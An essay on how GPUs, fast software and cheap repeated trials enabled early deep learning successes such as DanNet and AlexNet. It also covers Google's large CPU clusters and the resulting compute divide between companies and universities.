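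The result gives the conclusion only limited support. Convolutional networks had reached error rates of 0.40 per cent in 2003 and 0.39 per cent in 2006, before CUDA was available. The improvement from 0.39 to 0.35 per cent is four digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that a fast card let a crude design catch up with a more refined one. On this task, hardware could partly replace better algorithms, but the result doesn't show that hardware mattered more.

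### How much of the speed-up was real

Reported speed-ups varied widely, even for similar networks. In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke reported a speed-up of about 100 times. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2011) reported speed-ups of 2 to 24 times, depending on the network's layout.

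Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, argued that many of the large speedups reported for GPUs came from comparing carefully tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU programs. Some studies had used a laptop processor as the CPU. Lee's group tuned 14 common calculations for both a GTX 280 GPU and a quad-core Intel Core i7, and found the GPU only 2.5 times as fast on average. It multiplied matrices at 364 billion FLOP/s, 3.9 times as fast as the CPU's 94 billion. In two tests limited by memory speed, it was about five times as fast. These figures leave out the time to move data to the card, so they favour the GPU.

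Lee's group worked for Intel, which sold the competing processors. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) noted that Intel also helped fund a similar study at Georgia Tech. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel*, Nvidia spokesperson Andy Keane objected that it was unclear which programs Intel had run. This objection is weak because the paper lists its 14 calculations and where much of the code came from. Keane made a better point when he said the real myth was that any developer could easily get good performance out of a multi-core CPU.

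In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, Google researchers Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao showed how much a network's speed depends on the programmer. They timed a trained speech network as it processed one second of sound.

| Program | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| CPU, simple program | 3.89 |
| CPU, handling four numbers at once | 1.36 |
| CPU, with weights rounded to 8 bits and newer instructions | 0.47 |
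| GPU, one input at a time | 0.49 |
| GPU, 128 inputs at a time | 0.02 |

Someone could accurately report that the GPU was no faster than the CPU, or that it was nearly 200 times as fast, using the same network and the same two chips. The highest ratio compares the GPU's best case with an untuned CPU program. These times are for running a network, not training it. Training needs more precision than 8 bits provide, so the third row may not apply to it.

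The GPU's advantage in both GTX 280 experiments looks smaller against a well-tuned CPU. Training a restricted Boltzmann machine takes about 10 FLOP per weight for each example, because each update involves five matrix multiplications. Raina's CPU therefore ran at only 3.6 billion FLOP/s on the 45-million-weight layer. If the newer processor in Lee's tests had sustained its 94 billion FLOP/s on that layer, it would have processed a million examples in 80 minutes, compared with 29 minutes on the GTX 280. This is a best case for the newer CPU, which had twice as many cores as Raina's, but it reduces the GPU's advantage from 72-fold to less than threefold.

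The IDSIA networks updated their weights after every image, so the computer had to read all 12 million weights from memory each time. Memory speed probably mattered most to training time, and Lee's results suggest that GPUs are five times as fast as CPUs at work limited by memory speed. At that ratio, training the best network would have taken about 24 days on a well-tuned CPU instead of 190, and training all five networks would have taken about ten weeks.

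These estimates compare what the chips could do, but researchers had to choose among the programs they could get or write, and few could tune a CPU program as well as Intel's engineers. Programming in CUDA also took skill, but the effort could bring a much larger gain over the programs they already had. GPU hardware alone was perhaps three to five times as fast as CPU hardware, so the 40- and 70-fold gains also depended on software.

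### DanNet and the contests of 2011

IDSIA next applied the same approach to convolutional networks. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) described the program that became known as DanNet, after Dan Cireşan. Its networks alternated convolutional layers with max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest output from each small region. For the largest networks, one pass over the data took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a CPU, although the CPU version relied on the compiler for optimization. For small networks, the GPU was only a little over ten times faster.

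Depth helped these networks too. On MNIST, a network with seven hidden layers reached 0.97 per cent error after three passes, compared with 1.58 per cent for one with four. The deeper network took longer per pass but needed fewer passes. The final errors were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.38 per cent.

Faster training let researchers test wider networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but the gains were smaller and barely worth the extra time. Increasing the number of feature detectors in each layer from 100 to 300 made each pass almost five times as long and reduced the error only from 20.3 to 19.5 per cent. Going up to 400 brought no further improvement. Shifting the training images by up to 5 per cent had already cut the error from 28.9 to 20.3 per cent, and it lengthened each pass by only a fifth.

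DanNet then won a series of competitions. Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) lists a Chinese handwriting contest in May 2011, a traffic sign contest in August, and two contests in 2012 on medical and biological images. He argues that the only really important task at the time was speeding up known techniques with GPUs.

The traffic sign contest is the best documented. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports the results on 12,630 test images of German signs in 43 classes.

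| Entrant | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46 |
| Best human | 99.22 |
| Average human | 98.84 |
| Sermanet and LeCun, one convolutional network | 98.31 |
| Random forests, a method based on decision trees | 96.14 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method | 95.68 |

The people in the test sorted isolated, often blurred pictures in an unfamiliar program, so the result does not mean that computers recognize road signs better than drivers do. IDSIA's committee took about 50 hours to train, at two hours per network. Training would have taken four months if it had been 60 times slower, or about six days if it had been 2.8 times slower, the difference Lee's group measured for convolutions.

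The runner-up's entry was also a convolutional network, and it had almost matched IDSIA's in the online qualifying round, with 1.03 per cent error against 1.02. Teams could submit repeatedly in that round and learn about the test images from their scores, which may have narrowed the gap. Before the final, IDSIA added more networks to its committee, which relied on cheap computing. It also improved its method by training the networks on contrast-adjusted versions of the images, a change partly inspired by the runner-up's approach.

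## How many cheap trials led to better designs

The IDSIA group compared five large designs in 15 days. Searching a wide range of designs can take hundreds or thousands of trials, so the price of each trial matters even more.

### How many trials a search needs

Suppose a researcher draws designs at random from a large family, tests each one and keeps the winner. If a fraction q of the family is good enough, each draw misses with probability 1 − q, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one draw succeeds is therefore

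P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

A researcher who tries designs at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding one of the best 1 per cent in 10 trials, a 63 per cent chance in 100 and a 95 per cent chance in 300. In general, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/q trials, where q is the fraction of designs that are good enough. If the price of a trial falls tenfold, the same budget buys ten times as many trials, which gives the researcher the same chance of finding designs that are ten times rarer.

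More trials can turn up rarer designs, but these may be only slightly better. If the best 1 per cent of networks misclassify 10 per cent of images and the best 0.1 per cent misclassify 9.9 per cent, going from 300 trials to 3,000 lowers the error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the researcher can tell which design is best, but test scores depend partly on luck. If 2,500 models guess at random whether each of 300 pictures shows a car or a plane, they get 50 per cent right on average, but the luckiest gets about 60 per cent. Among ten such models, the luckiest gets about 54 per cent. Because a larger search exaggerates the winner's score more, the researcher has to test the winner again on pictures not used to choose it. Testing it on new tasks is better still, since a design may suit one task better than others.

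### Random search

Researchers usually chose hyperparameters by hand, by grid search or by both. In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tests every combination. Testing four values for each of four hyperparameters requires 256 training runs.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tested the simpler plan of drawing every value at random for each trial. This helps when only some hyperparameters matter. Suppose the learning rate affects the result and the size of the starting weights does not. Nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different learning rates.

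Bergstra and Bengio returned to a 2007 study in which they had both taken part. That study used eight sets of small images, including plain, rotated and cluttered digits, and grid searches that averaged 100 trials. When they trained networks with one hidden layer and seven hyperparameters, random searches of 8 trials did as well as the grid searches or better. On the plain digits, 4 or 8 trials often reached the same accuracy as much larger searches. They inferred that between an eighth and a quarter of possible settings were about as good as the best. If the fraction is a quarter, 8 trials have a 90 per cent chance of finding a good setting.

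The search took more trials when the researchers added several ways of preprocessing the images, many of which hurt performance. They needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, and with 64 or more they found better networks than the narrower search had produced.

The grids did badly because only one to four of the seven hyperparameters had much effect on any one dataset, according to a statistical analysis of the trials. The learning rate always mattered, but which others did depended on the dataset. For example, the number of hidden units mattered for telling tall rectangles from wide ones, while a penalty on large weights mattered for rotated digits. A researcher with a new dataset could not know which hyperparameters to leave out of a grid.

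Cutting the number of trials from 100 to 8 saves about as much compute as the 10- to 13-fold speed-ups that graphics cards gave small networks. Random search also costs nothing to adopt. Researchers who ran large grids on cheap hardware could have got part of the same benefit by using random search instead.

Random search worked less well for deep belief networks, which had up to 32 hyperparameters. A grid with just two values for each of the 32 would need more than 4 billion trials. In the 2007 study, researchers had combined small grids with their own judgement and used an average of 41 trials per dataset. With 128 random trials, Bergstra and Bengio found a better network on one dataset, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. Experience with similar networks could therefore replace a good deal of compute. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* also found random search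 unreliable for deep belief networks, and reported better results from programs that used earlier trials to choose the next one.

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* reported that several recent records in image classification had come from better settings of existing techniques rather than new techniques. People had traditionally chosen these settings because they are efficient when only a few trials are possible, but computer clusters and GPUs had made it possible to run many more.

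Bergstra and Bengio compared the networks on validation sets, which are examples kept out of training, and then measured accuracy on 50,000 separate test images. Most of the validation sets had 2,000 images, too few to separate the best networks reliably. The researchers therefore averaged the test scores of the leading networks, weighting each score by the probability that its network was the best.

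### Thousands of vision models on games consoles

Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues ran a far larger search in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation* (2009). They screened computer models loosely based on the brain's visual system. They took the idea from molecular biology, where laboratories test large numbers of candidates to find the few that work.

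Each model had three layers, and each layer applied between 16 and 256 small filters at every position in the image, much as a convolutional network does. The computer defined each model by drawing random values for 52 parameters, including the number and size of the filters, how strongly neighbouring units suppressed one another, and how the filters learned.

The filters learned from video without labels. For each patch of a frame, the computer found the filter that matched it best and changed that filter to resemble the patch more closely. The group trained 2,500 models on clips from the television series *Law & Order*, 2,500 on computer-generated video of tumbling cars and planes, and 2,500 on similar video of boats.

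After this stage the filters stayed fixed, and the group screened all 7,500 models on one task, telling cars from planes. It passed pictures of both through each model and trained a support vector machine to classify them from the model's output. It used 150 training pictures and 150 test pictures of each kind, in which the vehicles varied widely in position, size, angle and background. The group repeated this with ten random divisions of the pictures and averaged the scores.

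Scores for the *Law & Order* models ranged from 50 per cent (chance) to more than 80 per cent. Luck alone can't explain the best scores, since the luckiest of 2,500 guessers would get only about 60 per cent on a single test, and less when averaged over ten tests. Pinto and colleagues estimated that about one model in 500 was good, but this figure is rough because it is also the share they selected for further study, five from each 2,500. At that rate, 100 trials would have an 18 per cent chance of including a good model, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 1,500.

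The group ran the search in about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles. Like a GPU, the console's main chip, IBM's Cell processor, does many calculations at once, and the games market had made it cheap. The search took about 3,900 console-hours, or about half an hour per model.

Pinto and colleagues estimated that the same search would have taken more than two years, about 100 times as long, on equally expensive equipment running ordinary MATLAB code. In one week, that equipment could have tested about 70 models, with a 13 per cent chance of including one of the good ones. Half an hour of work on a console would have taken about two days on a conventional machine of the same price. That delay is manageable for a single model, so the consoles were valuable because they allowed so many trials.

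The factor of 100 comes from a comparison with slow code, and the group acknowledged that faster CPU programs were possible. Vanhoucke's group at Google tuned a CPU program to run eight times as fast. A similar gain here would have cut the two years to about three months, which is long for one experiment but possible.

### Testing the winners on new tasks

The group then gave the best five models from each set four further tests:

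- new pictures of cars and planes
- computer-generated boats and animals
- two computer-generated faces
- photographs of two real people, cut out and pasted onto random backgrounds

For comparison, the group ran five published vision systems on the same pictures. The best *Law & Order* model beat all five on every test, and a combination of the top five models did better still. The advantage was large on the photographs of real people, even though the group had chosen its models using artificial vehicles. The models also performed about as well when the group retrained them on other clips or from other random starting filters. The search had therefore found designs of some general use, not just ones that had scored well by luck.

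Some of the published systems used for comparison could adapt their filters to each new test, an advantage the group's own models lacked. But the group tested the published systems as they were, without searching through thousands of variants of each. A similar search might have improved them too, so the result is better evidence for the value of searching than for this family of models.

Pinto and colleagues learned less about why the best models worked. They used a linear regression to relate all 52 parameters to the scores. Parameters for suppression between neighbours, activation and pooling were slightly over-represented among the significant ones, but the difference between groups of parameters could easily have been chance (p = 0.338). The five best models shared somewhat more settings than five random models would, which could also have been chance (p = 0.136). The paper plots four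 parameters as examples. All five of the best models had the same value for one and low values for another, but their values for the other two varied widely.

Bergstra and Bengio later suggested why such searches succeed. A few thousand random trials cover almost none of the possible combinations of 52 parameters, but they can still cover the important parameters well if most of the 52 hardly matter.

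### Small photographs and cuda-convnet

Alex Krizhevsky also made many trials possible by writing fast software for ordinary graphics cards. One of his early programs trained networks with one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs that IDSIA also used. On his website, Krizhevsky writes that it ran about 140 times as fast on a GTX 280 as a C program did on an Intel processor. He adds that the gap would probably be smaller if Intel included convolution in its own mathematical library, which fits the findings of Lee's group.

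Krizhevsky started his next program, cuda-convnet, in June 2011. It could train networks of any depth, with layers connected in any arrangement without loops. Users could specify a new network without writing new GPU code, so trying another design took little programming. The *cuda-convnet* page gives training times for four CIFAR-10 networks. The last column below is calculated from those times.

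| Test error | Training time | Training images | Possible runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 80 seconds | unchanged | 1,080 |
| 18% | 20 minutes | unchanged | 72 |
| 13% | 25 minutes | shifted and mirrored | 58 |
| 11% | 75 minutes | shifted and mirrored | 19 |

IDSIA's largest networks had reached 19.5 per cent error on the same photographs. With cuda-convnet, a researcher could beat that in 20 minutes and test many changes in a day. If a card was only five times as fast as a well-tuned CPU, a 25-minute run would take about two hours on the CPU, and a day would have allowed about 12 trials instead of 58.

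### AlexNet's training and victory

Krizhevsky extended cuda-convnet to use two cards, and this version trained AlexNet. The network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and the time the researchers were willing to wait.

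Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates the arithmetic in one run. AlexNet had about a billion connections, and training made 90 passes over the images, so the rule used for LeNet-5 gives

2 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about 260,000 times the total for LeNet-5. To finish in five and a half days, the cards had to average 1.4 trillion FLOP/s, which is 43 per cent of their combined peak. Krizhevsky's code therefore used the cards about as well as Epoch AI assumes for networks of this kind.

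The ImageNet competition allowed each program five possible labels for a picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong, a measure called top-5 error. In 2012 the team's entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, all AlexNets or close variants.

The team had done most of its experiments on images from the 2010 competition, whose test labels were public. Repeated tests on those images could have made the design look better than it was, because the best result of many trials is usually partly luck. But the 2012 test labels were secret, so that competition was a fresh test, and a lead of 10.9 percentage points over so many images can't be luck.

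### What happened when the team removed parts

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several features of the network helped on the 2010 images. The table also includes top-1 error, which counts only the network's first choice of label.

| Feature | Cut in top-1 error (points) | Cut in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, with up to twice as many filters per convolutional layer | 1.7 | 1.2 |
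| Response normalisation, which makes neighbouring filters compete | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random changes to the colours of training images | more than 1 | not given |
| Pooling over regions that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The top-5 gains in the table add up to 2.7 points, a quarter of the winning margin. Their combined effect may differ from that sum, and the team measured them on a different year's images. Even so, a version without these refinements would probably have won by a wide margin.

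Other features mattered more. Removing any one of the convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1 per cent of the weights. The team also trained on random patches of each image and their mirror images. Without this, they wrote, the network would have memorised too much of the training set, forcing them to use a much smaller network. Dropout, which switches off half the units in a layer at random for each example, also reduced memorisation but roughly doubled the number of training steps.

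The team ranked the activation function as the most important of the design's unusual features. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. In a test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25 per cent training error six times as fast as one with an older S-shaped function. If the same ratio applied to AlexNet, a six-day run would have taken 36 days with the older function. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older function.

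### What one machine could finish in a year

Each full run took five to six days, so a machine running nonstop could complete only 60 to 73 of them in the year Krizhevsky spent retraining the network.

The team must have used some of those runs for things other than search. Training the seven networks in the competition entry would take at least 35 to 42 days on one such machine, and two of them needed extra time because the team first trained them on a larger set of images. The reported comparisons also cover at least nine reduced versions of the network, including one for each convolutional layer, with that layer removed. If the team trained these versions fully, that took another 45 to 54 days. That leaves 45 to 57 runs for everything else, which would give a random search about a 40 per cent chance of finding a design in the top 1 per cent.

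Thoroughly tuning response normalisation alone at full size would have taken the team more than a year. It has four constants, which the team chose using a validation set. Trying every combination of three values for each would take 81 runs, or 405 days at five days per run. On CIFAR-10, at 25 minutes per run, the same search would take about 34 hours.

Most of the exploration therefore probably took place on small datasets, or in large runs that Krizhevsky stopped early. The AlexNet paper provides some direct evidence for the small datasets, as it reports CIFAR-10 tests of both ReLUs and response normalisation. Normalisation reduced the error of a four-layer network from 13 to 11 per cent, the same two figures listed with the training times for cuda-convnet. The program's list of changes shows that Krizhevsky added this kind of normalisation in March 2012, about half a year before the competition.

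Stopping runs early could also have saved a lot of time. One pass over the ImageNet images took about an hour and a half, so a researcher could abandon a badly chosen learning rate on the first day. But early results are a poor guide to small differences. In IDSIA's tests on handwritten digits, the deeper network's early lead had almost vanished by the end of training. Dropout would be especially easy to misjudge because it slows learning at first and improves results later.

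The participants' testimony supports the general picture but doesn't establish a particular number of trials. Hinton reviewed the text of Hsu's history and Krizhevsky clarified some points, which lends weight to its description of constant retraining. Hinton summed up Krizhevsky's part in it as "Alex made it work". The conference's records still hold a different abstract for the paper, which describes a network with 500,000 units and a top-5 error of 18.9 per cent on the 2010 images. The published version has 650,000 units and an error of 17.0 per cent, so the team apparently kept improving the design after writing the first abstract.

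Without GPUs, researchers could not have done enough large training runs. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that training AlexNet on a CPU would have taken well over a month. At that rate, one machine could have completed fewer than a dozen runs in a year, and training the seven networks in the winning entry would have taken most of that year.

### Which discoveries needed many trials

Pinto's models are the clearest example of designs found through many small trials. Good designs were rare and nobody knew how to predict them, so the group had to test thousands. AlexNet's response normalisation settings probably came from small trials too, followed by a few large runs to check that the feature still helped. ReLUs had a big enough advantage to show up in a single comparison of small networks, so a researcher with a slow computer could have found it.

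Some findings came only from large runs. Experiments on CIFAR-10, however many, could not have established that a convolutional network would beat the existing methods on ImageNet by 10.9 points, or that each of AlexNet's convolutional layers improved performance in a network that large. These discoveries took perhaps dozens of runs rather than thousands, but each run needed several days on two fast graphics cards.

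Small trials reduced the number of large ones needed. With cuda-convnet, Krizhevsky could catch programming mistakes and reject poor settings in minutes, before starting a run that would occupy the machine for most of a week. The refinements he found this way probably did not decide the 2012 result, given the large winning margin. Finding a workable learning rate, starting weights and activation function mattered more, because a large network with bad settings may learn nothing at all.

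## Who could take part, and what large clusters could do instead

A company with a data centre could do as much arithmetic on ordinary processors as AlexNet's designers did on their two graphics cards, so cheap cards may have determined only who started the boom, not whether it happened. Google's experiments from the same years are an example of what a rich organisation could do without GPUs.

### A billion connections on a thousand machines

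In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained them. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network to encode and reconstruct the frames. The network had a billion weights, about 80 times as many as IDSIA's best digit network. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. At the same speed per core, a quad-core desktop would have taken about 33 years.

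The group then searched the network for the unit that best separated faces from other pictures. It was right 81.7 per cent of the time. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 random filters scored 74 per cent. When the group retrained the network without the images in which a standard program found a face, the best unit scored only 72.5 per cent, so the original network had learned about faces from the videos. After further training with labels, the network sorted ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories with 15.8 per cent accuracy, 70 per cent higher than the previous best.

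To use so many machines, the group divided the network among 169 machines and ran five copies of it on different parts of the data. The copies sent their weight changes to central machines, which kept the current weights and sent them back on request. The copies did not wait for one another, so they often worked from slightly outdated weights. This worked in practice, although nobody had a good theory of why it was safe.

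The cluster was also inefficient. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, describes DistBelief, the software that managed it. A speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, but only 2.2 times as fast as on one. Adding more machines slowed it down because they spent too much time exchanging data. An image network with 1.7 billion weights ran about 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one, so each machine contributed about 15 per cent of what it could do alone.

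Running many copies of the network at once helped more. Google's cluster trained the speech network to the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. But the cluster ran as many as 200 copies against a single GPU, and Dean's group had aimed for speed "regardless of resource requirements". A company could therefore do without GPUs if it had so many ordinary machines that it could waste most of their capacity.

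### The same size of network on three machines

Andrew Ng, who had worked on both the Stanford GTX 280 experiments and Google's network, then tried with others to combine the two approaches by linking many GPUs together. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, explain that communication was the main obstacle. If each GPU holds a full copy of a network with 250 million weights, that copy takes up 1 gigabyte, and sending it to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds. The GPU needs only milliseconds to process an image. At 3 milliseconds per image, it would finish a batch of 96 in about 0.3 seconds and then wait at least 8 seconds for the transfer. Slower processors would spend a smaller share of their time waiting, so faster chips made slow connections between machines a bigger problem.

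Coates and colleagues connected their servers with Infiniband, a type of link used in supercomputers. It carries up to 56 gigabits a second, enough to move a gigabyte in about 0.14 seconds, and delivers a short message within microseconds. The group also avoided sending weights between GPUs. Each GPU handled the units connected to one region of the image, stored their weights, and exchanged only the values that neighbouring GPUs needed. These messages were small but frequent, so the short delay mattered as much as the high capacity.

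Programming the cards was difficult too. The group's first attempt at the main calculation ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. The researchers then changed the network so that blocks of units took input from the same patch. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications, which ran at 700 to 890 billion FLOP/s. Few laboratories had help like that of team member Bryan Catanzaro, who worked for Nvidia and had earlier programmed GPUs to run support vector machines.

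With three servers holding 12 gaming cards, the system could train a network with a billion weights in a couple of days. With 16 servers and 64 cards, it trained one with 11.2 billion weights in about three days. This made very large networks affordable, but nobody yet knew how to benefit from the extra size. The 11.2-billion-weight network did worse than one with 1.8 billion weights at recognising cats and human bodies, and its best face unit was right 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.2 per cent in the smaller network.

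### What the two systems cost

Press reports give different prices. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* repeats *Wired*'s figures, while SlashGear's *NVIDIA Talks Smarter Supercomputers For Better AI* gives Nvidia's.

| | Google's cluster | GPU system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, from *Wired* | about $1 million | about $20,000 |
| Cost, from Nvidia | $5 million | $33,000 |
| Power, from Nvidia | 600 kilowatts | 4 kilowatts |

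The GPU system was 50 times cheaper by the first estimate and 150 times cheaper by the second. Nvidia sold the cards, so it had a reason to make the gap look large. The Register also gives $20,000 as the cost of the 16-server system, which can't be right. If the cards cost about $499 each, as AlexNet's did, that system's 64 cards alone would cost about $32,000. The three-server system's 12 cards would cost about $6,000, so $20,000 is plausible for that system.

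These prices are for buying the equipment, and one experiment uses only a small part of the equipment's working life. If Google's machines lasted three years, three days of work used about $2,700 worth of a $1 million cluster, or $14,000 worth of a $5 million one, plus electricity. That was a trivial expense for a company with other work for the machines, but a university group without a data centre would have had to pay the full price. Cheap cards therefore made the most difference to people who didn't have a large cluster and couldn't borrow one.

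The 16,000-core experiment, which ran without cheap graphics cards, led Google to invest heavily in deep learning, according to MIT Technology Review. But the experiment drew partly on work done with cheaper hardware. It connected each unit to only a small patch of the image, which reduced the traffic between machines, and Le and colleagues cite the GTX 280 work among their sources for this idea. They also cite IDSIA's digit experiments as evidence that good results took long training.

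Google already had the machines but lacked people who could make deep networks work, so it also paid for people who had learned on cheap graphics cards. Within months of AlexNet's victory, it paid $44 million for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed, according to Understanding AI. That is nearly nine times the higher estimate of the cluster's cost.

### Speech recognition spreads from Toronto

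A university group got the first convincing deep learning result in speech recognition, and large companies soon took up the method. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton trained networks to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech, in a standard set of recordings called TIMIT. The network received 11 overlapping slices of sound and estimated which phone the middle slice belonged to. The best version got 23.0 per cent of phones wrong, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best earlier method.

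The group used one GPU in a Tesla S1070, which was part of Nvidia's line for high-performance computing and not a gaming card. A pass over the data with backpropagation took about 13 minutes. The group generally used layers of up to 2,048 units, with 4.2 million weights between two layers of that size. Raina's group had found that a GPU was 16 times as fast as a CPU on a layer that large. At that ratio, each pass would have taken about three and a half hours on a CPU.

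The Toronto researchers used the speed to compare networks with one to eight hidden layers and with layers of different widths. A second layer helped a lot, but results levelled off after four. Width hardly mattered. With four layers of 1,024, 2,048 or 3,072 units, the error stayed between 23.4 and 23.5 per cent. A patient researcher with a CPU could probably have matched the main result using the narrowest network, but would have taken much longer to find out that it was good enough.

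Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury report in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* that the Toronto network was only slightly better than the best existing single system, but Microsoft researchers found that the two made very different errors and decided that deep networks deserved more study. By 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, IBM and Google had written a joint overview of the approach. Microsoft, IBM and Google could have afforded more expensive hardware. Cheap hardware mattered most at the start, when the evidence was too weak to justify a large budget.

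Even GPUs were too slow for the researchers to find out why the method worked. Deng's group recalls that the original recipe relied on "a lot of intuitive guesses", and that nobody could run enough experiments to test them. One guess was that the networks needed pre-training. Later work showed that they didn't need it when there was plenty of labelled speech and the starting weights were the right size.

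### Shared programs and a slow start

By 2011, groups in Stanford, Toronto, Lugano and Brno had all trained networks on GPUs. *Parallel Training of Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Veselý, Burget and Grézl, 2010) describes the work at Brno University of Technology. At first, most groups had to write much of their own GPU code, but shared software removed a good deal of that work. Theano, which Bergstra, Bengio and others presented in 2010, translated a researcher's formulas for a network into a program for a CPU or a GPU. Torch and Caffe were also free to use.

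High Scalability's *Deep Learning without Deep Pockets* recommends these three libraries to newcomers and points out that most people already own a desktop computer whose graphics card they can upgrade cheaply. It adds that newcomers still need someone who can program the card well. With a shared library, one good programmer's work could speed up training in hundreds of laboratories. These libraries were less helpful to anyone who wanted to use many machines at once. Coates's group had to build its own system for moving data between GPUs, and hoped that somebody would turn such methods into a library.

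The available figures suggest that few people took advantage of cheap cards before 2012, despite Hinton's advice to buy them. CUDA downloads were falling, but they included every kind of scientific user, so use could still have grown among the few who trained neural networks. The ImageNet competition provides more direct evidence. According to Understanding AI, 11 teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011, and AlexNet was the first entry based on a deep network.

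Wide participation came after the boom had started, so it can't explain how the boom began. In *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, wrote that the number of developers using GPUs for deep learning had grown 25-fold in two years and that 1,500 AI start-ups had appeared. Those years fall well into the boom, and Nvidia, which sells GPUs, didn't explain how it arrived at the figures. At the beginning, low prices let a handful of people pursue an unpopular idea without having to persuade anyone to pay for a cluster. Once they had succeeded, thousands of others could copy them at little cost.

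### The compute divide

Public laboratories kept up with the largest experiments for a while. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (Ni, Pearce and colleagues, 2015) reports training a network with 15 billion weights on about 99 million images at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Training took eight days on 98 GPU machines. Most universities had nothing comparable, and researchers began to write about a "compute divide" between those who had large computers and those who did not.

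In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated AlexNet's victory as an unexpected shock that mainly affected AI conferences. They used trends at the other conferences to estimate how many AI papers each kind of institution would have published without the shock, then compared that estimate with the actual number.

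| Institutions | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The method measures the combined effect of everything that deep learning changed, and computing power is only part of that. Ahmed and Wahed note that large companies also had private datasets and hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. To connect the change to computing power, they analysed the papers' wording and found that large companies published more on deep learning than universities did. This is consistent with computing power being the cause, but it doesn't rule out the datasets or the hiring.

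Universities fell behind after a result that needed only two cheap cards, because researchers' demand for compute grew much faster than prices fell. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine learning models has doubled every six months since the early 2010s. Over ten years, that is a millionfold increase. At Epoch AI's average rate for GPUs, the compute a dollar buys rises about 17-fold in the same time, so the cost of a training run would have grown about 60,000-fold.

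Besiroglu's group examined 650 notable models and picked out those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights that appeared in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. Stanford had trained a network of that size on three machines in 2013, but later models of the same size learned from far more data.

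The hardware behind ordinary papers differed less. Among 2,333 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with company members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Some of the gap may reflect what people wanted to study, since universities work on a wider range of topics, many of which need little computing. Academics also turned to models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers studying Google's language model BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

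### What university researchers can use now

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers three out of five or lower. The group recruited respondents through social media, chat channels and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with complaints.

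Gaming cards are still the cheapest source of arithmetic. By the survey's prices, an RTX 3090 gaming card provides 70 trillion FLOP/s for $1,300, while an A100, made for data centres, provides 310 trillion for $19,000. The gaming card therefore provides more than three times as many FLOP/s per dollar but has less than a third of the memory. Khandelwal's group estimated how long different machines would take to train language models from the Pythia family.

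| Model | Two RTX 3090 cards, $4,000 | Four H100 data-centre cards, $130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 108 days | 8 days |
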